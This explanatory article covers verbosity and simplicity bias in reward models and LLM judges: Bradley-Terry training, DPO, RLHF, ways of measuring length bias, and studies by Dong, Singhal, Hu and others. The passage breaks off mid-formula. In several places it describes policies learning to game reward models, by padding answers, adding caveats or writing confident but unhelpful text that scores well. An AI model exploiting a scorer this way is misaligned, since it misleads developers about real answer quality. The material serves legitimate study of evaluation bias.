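# Verbosity bias and simplicity bias in reward models and LLM judges

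## How reward models and LLM judges score responses

Reward models and LLM judges are language models that score or compare the answers of other language models. Developers need them because most of what people ask a chatbot has no set correct answer to check against. A program can check a sum or run code, but it cannot tell whether a letter of condolence is any good, and paying people to read every answer costs too much. Developers train a reward model on examples of preferred and less preferred answers so that it can give any response a numerical score. An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to grade a response or pick the better of two. Both can favour a response because it is long (verbosity bias) or because it is short and plain (simplicity bias).

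### From a preference to a score

The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to the answers of many language models. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. Google's Flan-T5-XXL answered in two words, "Jacob Zuma". OpenAI's GPT-4 answered in 33, naming Cyril Ramaphosa and then using 20 words to warn that political positions change and that the user should check recent sources. The user preferred GPT-4's answer.

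A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Here the short answer seems to have been rejected because it was wrong, since Zuma had left office in 2018. But the user may also have liked the other answer's full sentence, its caveat, or its general air of care. The pair records only which answer was chosen, not why. The chosen answer isn't necessarily correct, either. Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that both answers in a pair can be right, or both wrong. Labelers may also reward confidence even when the answer is wrong, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

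Developers ask for comparisons because people find it easier to choose between two answers than to grade one accurately (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024, *RLHF Workflow*). Annotators often use a scale that runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers commonly reduce the mark to a win or loss before training. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method became the pattern for the field, annotators ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. Today a strong language model often makes the comparisons instead. Lambert reports that the teams behind the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 skipped even that step, taking their chosen answers from a large Qwen model and their rejected answers from a very small one.

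To turn pairs into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden strength, its reward r, and that the chance of answer a beating answer b depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function, σ, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer that leads by 1 point has a 73% chance, by 2 points 88%, and by 3 points 95%. A single score means nothing by itself, because rewards of 5 and 4 give the same prediction as rewards of −2 and −3. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a reward model a proxy and "not an absolute measurement device".

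The reward model itself starts out as an ordinary language model. Developers remove the last layer, which predicts the next word, and put in its place a small "head" that outputs one number. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, for instance, the network condenses a prompt and its answer into a list of 4,096 numbers. The head multiplies each of them by a weight and adds up the results. Training then adjusts both the head and the network beneath it so as to reduce this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

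$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

If an untrained reward model scores GPT-4's answer about South Africa 1 point below the two-word answer, it assigns a probability of only 27% to the user's actual choice, and the loss is 1.31. When training turns that deficit into a 1-point lead, the loss drops to 0.31. Training changes the weights most in response to pairs the model orders wrongly, and very little in response to pairs it already orders correctly by a wide margin.

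Liu and colleagues show that when the network is fixed and only the head is trained, fitting a reward model to pairs of chosen and rejected answers is logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. Any feature, such as accuracy, tone or word count, can therefore receive weight if it separates chosen from rejected answers across the dataset, whether or not it is a legitimate reason to prefer an answer.

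### Putting the score to work

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling. A language model writes n answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. If four answers score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user sees the first. This does not change the language model itself, although developers can also fine-tune it on the top-scoring answers, a technique called rejection sampling. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that, among methods that only sample and score, best-of-n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor when the aim is to win comparisons, which helps explain why such a simple method is so common. However, a larger n makes it more likely that the reward model will mistakenly give some answer a high score. A set of four answers may not include one that scores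 well for a bad reason, but a set of a thousand probably does.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) changes the language model and does without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can read a reward off the policy, which is the language model in training. Take the probability that the policy gives to an answer, divide it by the probability under the starting model, take the logarithm and multiply by a constant β. The result serves as the answer's reward, and putting it into the Bradley-Terry loss gives

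$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(\text{chosen})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{chosen})} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(\text{rejected})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{rejected})}\right)$$

where π is the policy and π_ref the starting model. Each update makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one, with the largest steps where the policy has the order wrong. (In practice, Lambert notes, both probabilities often fall and the rejected answer's falls further.) Whatever pattern runs through the preference pairs goes straight into the policy.

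Reinforcement learning against a reward model works in a loop. The policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. With people's preferences at the start of the chain, the whole process is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Without a brake, the policy can drift into strange text that happens to score well, so most developers subtract a penalty for distance from the starting model:

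$$\text{maximise} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, and KL the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved. For a single answer, the penalty is β times the logarithm of the same probability ratio that DPO uses. If β is 0.1, an answer that has become 148 times more probable loses half a reward point. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the main reason for the penalty is to keep the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. The penalty slows the policy's drift but doesn't stop it. Dong and colleagues cite an early run at the AI company Anthropic in which the average ratio passed e^25, or about 72 billion.

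### Judges that write their verdicts

An LLM judge writes a verdict in response to a prompt, so it has no scoring head and needs no preference pairs of its own. The standard formats come from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). In the pairwise format, the judge gets a question, two answers and instructions to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It then writes a short explanation and ends with a verdict of A, B or a tie. The prompt also includes an instruction not to let length influence the decision. This is in tension with the instruction to weigh depth and detail, since a more detailed answer is usually longer.

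For the question about South Africa, a reward model would return only two numbers. An LLM judge would return a paragraph, which might include the remark that Zuma is no longer president, and a reader could check that remark. This is an advantage, though the written reason may not be what determined the verdict.

In the single-answer format, the judge grades one response at a time. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) lists scales from 1–3 to 0–100. Single grades require fewer judgments than pairwise comparisons when there are many models, since ten models make 45 pairings and a hundred make 4,950. However, a judge may miss small differences between answers it never sees side by side, and the grades may shift when the judge model changes. Either format can include a reference answer. In a small test by Zheng and colleagues on maths questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong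 answer in 14 of 20 cases without a reference and in 3 of 20 with one.

The order of the answers can affect a pairwise judge's verdict. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers and then swapped their positions, its verdict stayed the same only 65% of the time. They suggest asking twice, once in each order, and calling the result a tie if the verdicts disagree. With such precautions, GPT-4 agreed with human raters in more than 80% of cases, about as often as the raters agreed with one another. The models tested are now years old, but the judging formats are still in use.

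Some scorers fall between the two types. Dong and colleagues also trained a language model on preference pairs to read both answers together and reply "A" or "B". They used the relative probability of the two letters as the probability that the first answer is better. Such a model compares answers without scoring each one separately.

### From verdicts to rankings, and back into training

AlpacaEval, a widely used benchmark, scores a model by its win rate against a fixed baseline model. Both models answer the same fixed set of 805 instructions, and for each one a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*). The win rate is the average of these probabilities. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on three instructions give a win rate of 60%. A model compared with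 itself gets 50%, and swapping the tested model and the baseline changes a win rate of 60% to 40%.

How far such a number can be trusted depends partly on how well it matches human opinion, which researchers usually measure with a correlation. A correlation coefficient measures how closely two quantities move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. At 1 they rise in perfect step, at 0 they show no such relationship, and at −1 one falls as the other rises. Using Spearman's coefficient, which compares rank orders, Dubois and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between AlpacaEval's ranking of models and that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers.

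A benchmark can match human rankings closely and still have a serious flaw. Dubois and colleagues ran the same version of GPT-4 through AlpacaEval twice, with the same judge. The model's win rate was 22.9% when they asked it to be concise and 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible.

A flaw in the scorer affects training as well as rankings when developers train on its scores. Suppose a reward model gives an extra half point to any answer that ends with a caveat like GPT-4's, whether or not the caveat is useful. By the Bradley-Terry formula, an answer with the caveat would have a 62% chance of beating an equally good answer without one. This raises the ranking of models that already add caveats, and training on the scores teaches the policy to add them too, because adding a caveat is an easier way to gain half a point than giving a better-informed answer about South Africa. Lambert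 calls the general pattern over-optimization, in which the reward keeps climbing while the real quality of the answers peaks and then declines. One of the textbook's examples is a verbose, confident-sounding answer that scores well without being more helpful.

A benchmark may not reveal that a policy has learned a reward model's bias if the benchmark's LLM judge has the same bias. The policy will then rank higher on the benchmark too, which will look to its developers like independent confirmation that the training worked. The risk grows when an LLM judge also labels the preference pairs, because the same bias can then affect the training data, the reward and the final test.

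## What counts as a bias about length

GPT-4's win rate on AlpacaEval nearly tripled when Dubois and colleagues asked it for detailed answers instead of concise ones. This suggests that the judge favors long answers, but the detailed answers may also have been better, in which case part of the increase was deserved. Calling the rest a bias requires specifying what an unbiased judge would have done.

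Length bias is a systematic effect of response length on a score or verdict that the quality of the response does not explain. Verbosity bias is length bias towards longer responses. Simplicity bias is a preference for shorter or plainer responses that quality does not explain. The part that concerns length fits into the Bradley-Terry formula as one extra term:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\big(q(a) - q(b) + k\,[\ell(a) - \ell(b)]\big)$$

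Here q is quality, ℓ is length in hundreds of words, and k is the bias: positive for a judge that favours long answers, negative for one that favours short answers, and zero for one that does neither. Suppose k is 0.5. Of two equally good answers, one that is 100 words longer wins 62% of the time. If the shorter answer is better by 3 points, however, the bias raises the longer one's chances only from 5% to 8%. So a length bias matters most between answers of similar quality. (A real judge's bias need not follow a straight line like this.)

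### What changes along with length

A longer answer usually contains more information. It may also contain more formatting, such as headings and bullet points, and more padding, which is text that adds no new useful information. Its language may be either harder or easier to read than that of a shorter answer. "Statins competitively inhibit hepatic HMG-CoA reductase, upregulating LDL receptors" is nine words long and means nothing to most patients. "Statins block an enzyme that your liver uses to make cholesterol. With less of its own to use, the liver takes more cholesterol out of your blood" is three times as long and much easier to read. A judge that favours short answers would pick the first version, while one that favours plain language would pick the second. Both preferences fall under simplicity bias, but they need separate tests.

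Researchers classify these biases differently. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) lists a preference for attractive formatting as a separate "beauty" bias. When testing for biases other than length, it uses only pairs whose rejected response is at most twice as long as the chosen one, so length could still have a considerable effect. Gu and colleagues separate out "concreteness bias", a preference for citations, numbers and technical terms whether or not they are accurate. *BiasScope* (2026) lists completeness and length separately. The categories overlap. Adding three citations to an answer makes it longer, more concrete and apparently more complete, so a verdict in its favour could count as evidence for any of these biases.

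The papers also disagree about whether a length bias has to favour longer responses. Gu and colleagues define length bias as favouring "a particular length" and treat verbosity bias as the common case. *BiasScope* also allows for a preference in either direction. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* counts only a preference for longer responses, so by its definition a judge that unfairly marks down long answers has no length bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found reward models that mark down long answers and called this a length bias "in the opposite direction".

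Papers more often describe that preference as conciseness or a reversed length bias than as "simplicity bias", which already has another meaning in deep learning. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the tendency of neural networks "to favor simple functions over complex ones". In one experiment in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), a network could have classified its data using one simple feature or any of 249 complex ones, but it relied entirely on the simple one. When the researchers scrambled that feature, performance fell to chance, although the complex features were unchanged.

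Simplicity bias in this older sense could cause verbosity bias. Word count is a much simpler feature than correctness, so a reward model might learn to use it first. Marty and colleagues theorize that a network moves from simple shortcuts to complex features only when it has enough data to make the added complexity worthwhile. They tested the theory on a semi-synthetic benchmark, not on reward models.

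### The argument that a judge is biased

The usual argument is that length affects the verdict because the judge picks longer answers more often than shorter ones, even though the longer answers are not better.

The first premise is easy to check and often true. For *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), Zarei, Chang and colleagues had four models summarise 200 science articles from the Guardian and four LLM judges compare the results. The longer summary won about 74% of the comparisons that had a winner, even though winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. The researchers then had the models rewrite their summaries until each was about a tenth as long as its article. The longer summary's share of wins fell to 57%, and the correlation between the length difference and the verdict fell from 0.25 to 0.16. Zarei and colleagues conclude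 that they had removed most of the verbosity bias. The rewriting did remove most of the difference in length, but summaries of equal length are also likely to contain more similar amounts of information, so we can't tell from this experiment which change affected the verdicts.

Testing the second premise requires a measure of quality that does not come from the judge. One approach is to pad an answer, aiming to change only its length, but Gu and colleagues point out that rewriting may also change the fluency or style. Another is to compare answers that a model wrote independently, but these may not be equally good.

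*Judging the Judges* (2026) pairs an original answer with either a padded version or a version with the end cut off. A judge that responds only to length will pick the longer answer in both cases. A judge that responds to quality will pick the original over the truncated version, but will call a tie or lean towards the original when the other version is padded. The padded pairs distinguish these two judges, and the truncated pairs catch a judge that shows no preference for padding only because it responds to neither length nor quality.

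Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because the judge may be responding to something that tends to come with length, such as detail or a confident tone. It may still be biased, but correcting for word count will not remove that bias.

### Words or information

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to find out what GPT-4 responds to when it prefers a longer answer. They split the quality that a judge sees in an answer into two parts:

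$$Q \propto D + H$$

D is desirability, the probability that the judge will accept the answer. It reflects qualities such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and is meant to be independent of length. H is information mass, the amount of information in the answer. It is estimated with a measure of entropy and grows with length. On this account, longer answers win mainly because they contain more information.

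Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 answer AlpacaEval's instructions in several styles. GPT-4 also judged each set against its ordinary answers, so a win rate of 50% would mean no difference. Repeating each ordinary answer three times tripled the length without adding information, and the win rate fell below 50%. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also did much worse than the ordinary ones. Answers won 66% of the time when the prompt asked for comprehensive coverage and 16% when it asked for brevity.

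They also asked GPT-4 to write answers of set lengths. Answers averaging 146 words won 21% of comparisons. The win rate rose to 47% at 355 words, 63% at 541 and 71% at 708, then fell to 67% at 913.

The repeated answers are good evidence that this judge did not reward length alone. But repetition is a crude kind of padding, and a judge that detects the same text appearing three times might still miss a paragraph that restates the previous one in new words.

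The formula is less convincing than the experiments. The entropy measure was still rising at 913 words, where the win rate dropped. Hu and colleagues suggest that very long answers lose desirability, for example by becoming less consistent, but they did not measure that loss separately. If desirability can account for whatever information mass fails to explain, it is hard to see what result would count against the theory. Entropy also doesn't measure whether the reader needs the information. For example, a history of the thermometer would add information to an answer about the boiling point of water without improving it.

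The same study shows how easily one can mistake a reasonable preference for a bias. Hu and colleagues had ten reward models score the brief, ordinary and comprehensive answers. All ten scored the comprehensive answers highest and the brief ones lowest, which Hu and colleagues present as length bias. But the comprehensive answers had more content, and the study's human raters also preferred them to the ordinary answers.

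A judge can also overvalue information itself, which is a bias, but mostly not one about length. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) studied models that judge answers to questions about images. They define an informative answer as one that goes well beyond a minimal reply. As a judge, GPT-4o's rate of agreement with human raters was 59 percentage points higher when they had preferred the more informative answer than when they had preferred the less informative one. Among pairs of nearly equal length, the gap was still 45 points. GPT-4o had also decided which answers were more informative, which is a weakness in the design, but something other than length was clearly affecting its verdicts. In one example, it preferred an answer that gave a name for a park over one that correctly said the picture didn't show the name.

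### Questions that call for longer answers

A reader may not want extra information even if it is useful. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that the right length depends on the question. They suggest that someone who asks for an explanation suitable for a five-year-old usually wants a full one, while someone who asks what gives garlic its spice wants a direct answer. They call the first kind of question length-sensitive and the second length-neutral. If they are right, a judge that prefers the longer answer to the first question and the shorter answer to the second is not biased.

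The distinction makes sense, but the main experiment by Bu and colleagues doesn't test it. They used WebGPT, a dataset in which people compared answers to open-ended questions, and classed a pair as length-neutral if the chosen answer was the shorter one and length-sensitive otherwise. This sorts the pairs by which answer won rather than by what the user asked. If a question called for a long answer but the short one won because the long one was wrong, the pair would still count as length-neutral.

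In an analysis of Reddit posts, the correlation between human ratings and length varied between forums on academia, cooking, baking and legal advice. This fits the idea that people want more length on some subjects than on others, though longer posts on some forums may also be better informed.

### Three measures of length bias

The simplest measure is the reward-length correlation, which is how closely scores rise with length across many responses. It requires no labels, but it doesn't separate bias from quality, because good answers are sometimes longer. Pooling answers to different prompts is also risky, because Bradley-Terry training only teaches a reward model to compare answers to the same prompt. An essay outscoring a one-line sum is therefore very weak evidence of length bias.

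A more direct approach is to measure preferences on pairs altered only in length. Fein and colleagues did this with primary-school maths problems, where it is easy to hold correctness fixed. For each problem they collected a correct answer, an incorrect answer of similar length (both averaged under 200 words) and a padded version of the correct answer, averaging 477 words. They then checked how often a reward model scored each correct version above the incorrect one. An unbiased model should do equally well with both versions. It can still score the concise correct answer above the padded one, as many readers would, but it shouldn't score a wrong answer above a correct one because the correct one is long.

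The accuracy gap is a judge's accuracy on ordinary pairs whose better response is longer, minus its accuracy on those whose better response is shorter. A positive gap points to verbosity bias and a negative gap to a preference for short answers. Zou and colleagues define length bias as this gap. Bu and colleagues report that a standard reward model was right on 81% of the pairs in which people chose the longer answer and 36% of those in which they chose the shorter, which amounts to a gap of about 45 points.

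An invented example shows why the gap is more informative than a count of how often the longer answer wins. Two judges each see 200 pairs:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs whose longer answer is better | 100 | 160 |
| Judged correctly | 90 (90%) | 120 (75%) |
| Pairs whose shorter answer is better | 100 | 40 |
| Judged correctly | 60 (60%) | 30 (75%) |
| Overall accuracy | 75% | 75% |
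| Times the judge picks the longer answer | 130 (65%) | 130 (65%) |
| Accuracy gap | +30 points | 0 |

Judge A picks the longer answer 90 times when it is better and 40 times when it isn't. Judge B does so 120 times when it is better and only 10 times when it isn't. The totals are the same, and so is the overall accuracy, but only Judge A is biased. In general, if the longer answer is better in a share p of the pairs, and the judge's accuracy is a_L on those pairs and a_S on the rest, then

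$$\text{share of longer answers picked} = p\,a_L + (1 - p)(1 - a_S)$$

The share of pairs in which a judge picks the longer answer therefore depends on the mix of pairs as well as on the judge. Comparing it with the share in which the longer answer is better doesn't solve the problem, because random mistakes pull the judge's share towards 50%. Judge B picks the longer answer in 65% of pairs when it is better in 80%. The gap comes from random mistakes, though it could look like a bias towards short answers.

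The accuracy gap has weaknesses of its own. If pairs in which the shorter answer is better are harder to judge, even an unbiased judge will have a positive gap. The gap may also reflect a preference for detail or formatting rather than length. And a judge that favors answers that are too long on some questions and too short on others can have a gap near zero because the two errors cancel out.

The measures can also give different results for the same model. After Bu and colleagues corrected a reward model for length, its reward-length correlation was −0.02, which suggests no bias, but it still had an accuracy gap of 16 points. They also propose a measure that combines two of the methods. They lengthen the chosen answers and shorten the rejected ones, do the reverse, and compare the model's accuracy in the two cases. They report only the size of the difference, so a model that favours long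 answers can get the same result as one that favours short answers.

### Human raters prefer longer answers too

Accuracy usually means agreement with human raters, who often favour longer answers themselves. In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) had people and GPT-4 compare answers in ten Indian languages, with three people judging each pair. Both favoured the longer answer, people slightly more than GPT-4. When the answers differed by 40 to 100 words, GPT-4 chose the longer one about 60% of the time. The preference weakened when the difference exceeded 100 words, perhaps because the models' longest answers in these languages contained gibberish.

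In the study by Hu and colleagues, 25 technology industry workers and GPT-4 compared the same answers. The workers gave the brief answers a win rate of 11% and the comprehensive ones 62%, while GPT-4 gave them 16% and 66%. The gap was about 50 points for both, so GPT-4 seems to have preferred detail about as strongly as the workers did.

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) found more of a difference when it compared twelve judges with human annotators on 2,205 pairs in seven languages. Ten of the judges favoured longer answers more often than the annotators did. Where the annotators themselves leaned towards length, random errors can't easily explain this, because they would have pulled the rate at which judges chose the longer answer towards 50%.

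Preference datasets are weaker evidence about people. Hu and colleagues found that chosen answers were generally longer than rejected ones across 14 popular datasets, and attributed this to human labelling. But one of the 14, UltraFeedback, takes its ratings from a language model. The difference in length can also be tiny. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined a dataset in which chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected answers 940.

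*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most careful experiment with human raters. The researchers prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to do legal tasks at three levels of quality, and practising lawyers compared the results. The better answer was almost always longer. The researchers then had the model rewrite the weaker answers to reverse the difference in length. For example, if the excellent answer had 1,000 words and the weaker one 700, the new version had about 1,300. Twelve of the lawyers judged 300 of these altered pairs, and the share of comparisons in which they preferred the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

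If the rewriting changed nothing but length, simple arithmetic separates the two influences. Let Q be the excellent answer's advantage from quality and L its advantage from being longer:

$$0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad 0.437 = 0.5 + Q - L$$

This gives L = 13.3 percentage points and Q = 7.0, so about two-thirds of the original advantage was associated with length. The estimate is rough because only twelve lawyers took part. Yang and colleagues also warn that they cannot separate length bias from real quality, since the versions with another 600 words may contain more useful analysis.

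Whether a judge that copies such raters is biased depends on its purpose. If it is meant to predict which answer people will choose, sharing their preference for length makes it accurate. Zou and colleagues take this view by treating human raters as unbiased by definition, although they later concede that raters have biases too. If the judge is meant to find the better answer, any part of the raters' preference for length that quality doesn't explain is a bias, and the judge inherits it. None of these studies establishes how large that part is.

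This uncertainty also affects the accuracy gap. Suppose the longer answer is truly better in 100 of 200 pairs, and the raters choose it in all 100 but also mistakenly choose it in 20 of the other pairs. A judge that identifies the truly better answer 75% of the time, regardless of length, will agree with the raters on 80 of the 120 pairs where they chose the longer answer (67%) and on 60 of the 80 where they chose the shorter one (75%). The judge has no length bias, but its gap is −8 points, so it appears to favour shorter answers. A judge that copied all the raters' choices, including their mistakes, would have a gap of zero.

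## Verbosity bias in reward models: Dong et al. (2024) and its causes

A reward model that only slightly favours long answers can train a policy to write much longer ones. Dong and colleagues encountered this in 2024 while developing an open recipe for iterative RLHF. In each round of training, the policy writes new answers, a reward model ranks them, and the policy learns from the ranking. Dong and colleagues started with Meta's LLaMA-3-8B, which they first fine-tuned on example conversations. After three rounds, the model scored much higher on chatbot benchmarks, and its answers were considerably longer than before.

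Some of the extra length was useful. For the question "What is Gremolata?", a model trained on a fixed set of preference pairs wrote a paragraph of about 120 words on the Italian garnish. The iteratively trained model wrote about 230 words, with numbered lists of ingredients and their proportions. A cook would probably prefer the second answer, but someone who had just seen the word on a menu might not.

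### Two reward models, prompt by prompt

To investigate the reward model's part in this, Dong and colleagues took 2,000 prompts and had the starting model answer each one several times (8 according to the paper's text, 16 according to the figure caption). They then calculated the correlation between reward and answer length for each prompt. The mean correlation was 0.06 for their own reward model and 0.19 for UltraRM-13B, an open reward model built on the older LLaMA-2.

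Computing the correlation separately for each prompt avoids the problem with pooling, but it still doesn't separate bias from quality. Both mean correlations are small. If every prompt had the mean correlation, length would account for about 4% of the variation in UltraRM's rewards and 0.4% of the variation in the other model's. Correlations for individual prompts ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, as one would expect with so few answers per prompt. But an average over 2,000 prompts has a margin of error of only about 0.02, so even a mean correlation of 0.06 is unlikely to be due to chance.

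### Longer answers in the training data

Dong and colleagues suggest that training data explain part of the difference between the two reward models. They trained theirs on ten datasets, including three (UltraInteract, OpenOrca and Capybara) whose preferred answers are shorter on average than the rejected ones. The lengths below are in tokens, word fragments that average about four characters in English.

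| Dataset | Source of the preferences | Pairs | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 340,025 | 280 | 211 |
| UltraInteract | GPT-4 | 161,927 | 397 | 417 |
| HH-RLHF | People | 115,396 | 82 | 74 |
| SHP | Reddit users | 93,301 | 174 | 89 |
| CodeUltraFeedback | GPT-3.5 | 50,156 | 428 | 401 |
| HelpSteer | People | 37,131 | 116 | 89 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People | 26,874 | 70 | 75 |
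| Capybara | GPT-4 | 14,811 | 348 | 402 |
| OpenOrca | GPT-4 | 6,926 | 165 | 261 |
| Argilla-Math | GPT-4 | 2,418 | 277 | 265 |

The preferred answers in the whole mixture are on average about 35 tokens longer than the rejected ones, weighted by the number of pairs. Without the three datasets, the difference would be about 52 tokens. The suggestion is therefore plausible, and it also fits with the correlation shrinking but not disappearing. But the two reward models also differ in size and base language model. A proper test would train the same model with and without the three datasets, which Dong and colleagues did not do.

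The imbalance appears with both human and AI labellers. Reddit users favoured comments about twice as long as the ones they passed over, and GPT-4 favoured longer answers in UltraFeedback. In both cases the longer text may often have been better. In UltraInteract, which pairs correct solutions to reasoning problems with incorrect ones, longer answers have no advantage.

### Why a reward model picks up length

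A modest imbalance in the data can produce a reward model that depends heavily on length. The clearest evidence comes from an earlier study, *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which trained LLaMA-7B reward models on three datasets. The first was WebGPT, and the second was Stack, which consists of technical questions from Stack Exchange and uses upvotes to decide which answer is preferred. In the third, RLCD, a language model wrote both the good and the bad replies, following instructions such as "be unhelpful" for the bad ones.

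Always choosing the longer answer would pick the preferred answer in 56% of pairs in WebGPT, 60% in Stack and 63% in RLCD, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet among eight answers to the same prompt, Singhal and colleagues found average correlations between reward and length of 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67, respectively.

Part of the reason is probably that length is much easier for a network to detect than correctness. Singhal and colleagues tracked the gap between the chosen and rejected rewards for every training pair over several passes through the data, to see which pairs the reward models were learning from. The gap stayed close to zero for most pairs, so the model never learned to tell those answers apart. In most of the pairs it ordered correctly and confidently, the chosen answer was longer. When it was confident and wrong, it had usually given the longer answer a higher reward even though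 the shorter one was labeled as better.

This suggests that a small group of easy pairs taught the models to rely on length. However, when Singhal and colleagues retrained on about half of the data, keeping pairs on which the model had low confidence, the correlation fell substantially only for Stack, from 0.55 to 0.31. It was still 0.67 for WebGPT and 0.57 for RLCD, so the easy pairs can't be the whole explanation.

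In a second experiment, Singhal and colleagues tested the effect of the imbalance by discarding pairs until the chosen answer was longer as often as it was shorter, and by similar amounts. The correlation dropped to −0.13 for WebGPT and −0.09 for Stack, which is good evidence that the imbalance caused the bias there. For RLCD it fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. Perhaps the helpful replies in RLCD differ from the unhelpful ones in some other way that tends to come with length, such as detail, but the experiment doesn't show what it is.

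Balancing also lowered the WebGPT model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, hardly better than guessing. Some of that loss may be due to the smaller dataset. Still, it seems that this reward model had learned little apart from length, which helps to explain why its correlation was so high. Suppose that the reward consists of a length term, with a bias of k points per 100 words, and a remainder that has nothing to do with length. Among answers to one prompt, the correlation is then

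$$\rho = \frac{k\,s_\ell}{\sqrt{s_q^2 + k^2 s_\ell^2}}$$

where s_ℓ is the standard deviation of length, in hundreds of words, and s_q the standard deviation of the remainder. Take k = 0.5 and s_ℓ = 1. If the remainder has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the correlation is 0.71, close to the WebGPT figure. If the reward model responds more strongly to other things and the remainder has a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the correlation is 0.20, close to UltraRM's. The bias is the same half point per 100 words in both.

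So the drop from 0.72 in 2023 to 0.19 or 0.06 in 2024 doesn't prove that later reward models gave less weight to length, since they may have given more weight to everything else. That would still be an improvement, because the same length bias would change the outcome of fewer comparisons.

### How training magnifies the preference

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), combines the steps in its Proxy Compression Hypothesis. People care about many qualities in an answer, and a reward model must compress them into one number. Features that are easy to represent, such as length, are preserved better than subtler ones such as conciseness. Training then pushes the policy towards whatever raises the number most easily, and writing more is easier than reasoning better. As further evidence, the survey cites a study in which reward models that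 grade each step of a solution gave longer steps higher scores even when the logic was the same.

The hypothesis is a reasonable summary, but it makes no prediction about how much longer the answers will get. Some arithmetic on the procedure of Dong and colleagues shows how even a weak correlation could matter. In each round the policy wrote several answers to each of 20,000 prompts. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one, the lowest-scoring became the rejected one, and DPO trained the policy on the resulting pairs. With eight answers per prompt and normally distributed rewards, the best and the worst are about 2.8 standard deviations apart on average. If length rises with reward in a straight line, the expected difference in length is

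$$\text{chosen length} - \text{rejected length} \approx 2.8 \, \rho \, s_\ell$$

If lengths have a standard deviation of 100 tokens, a correlation of 0.06 makes the chosen answers about 17 tokens longer than the rejected ones, and a correlation of 0.19 makes them about 54 tokens longer. Neither difference would stand out in a single pair. But most of what separates two answers is specific to the prompt, while the difference in length points the same way across thousands of them. The next round then starts from a policy that already writes at greater length. (The correlation itself may also change during training, since Dong and colleagues measured it only on the starting model's answers.)

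Singhal and colleagues saw answers grow longer when they trained policies against their three reward models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The average answer went from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. To find out how much of the gain in reward came from length, they sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each band. Within these bands, only 2% of the gain remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The Stack figure was probably higher because the starting answers were already near the length limit.

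The WebGPT figure is less reliable than it looks because few answers from before and after training fell into the same length bands. With a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, the two sets overlapped more and the share of the gain not explained by length rose to 15%, so length still accounted for most of the gain.

### A reward for length and nothing else

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the learned reward with one that depended only on length:

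$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

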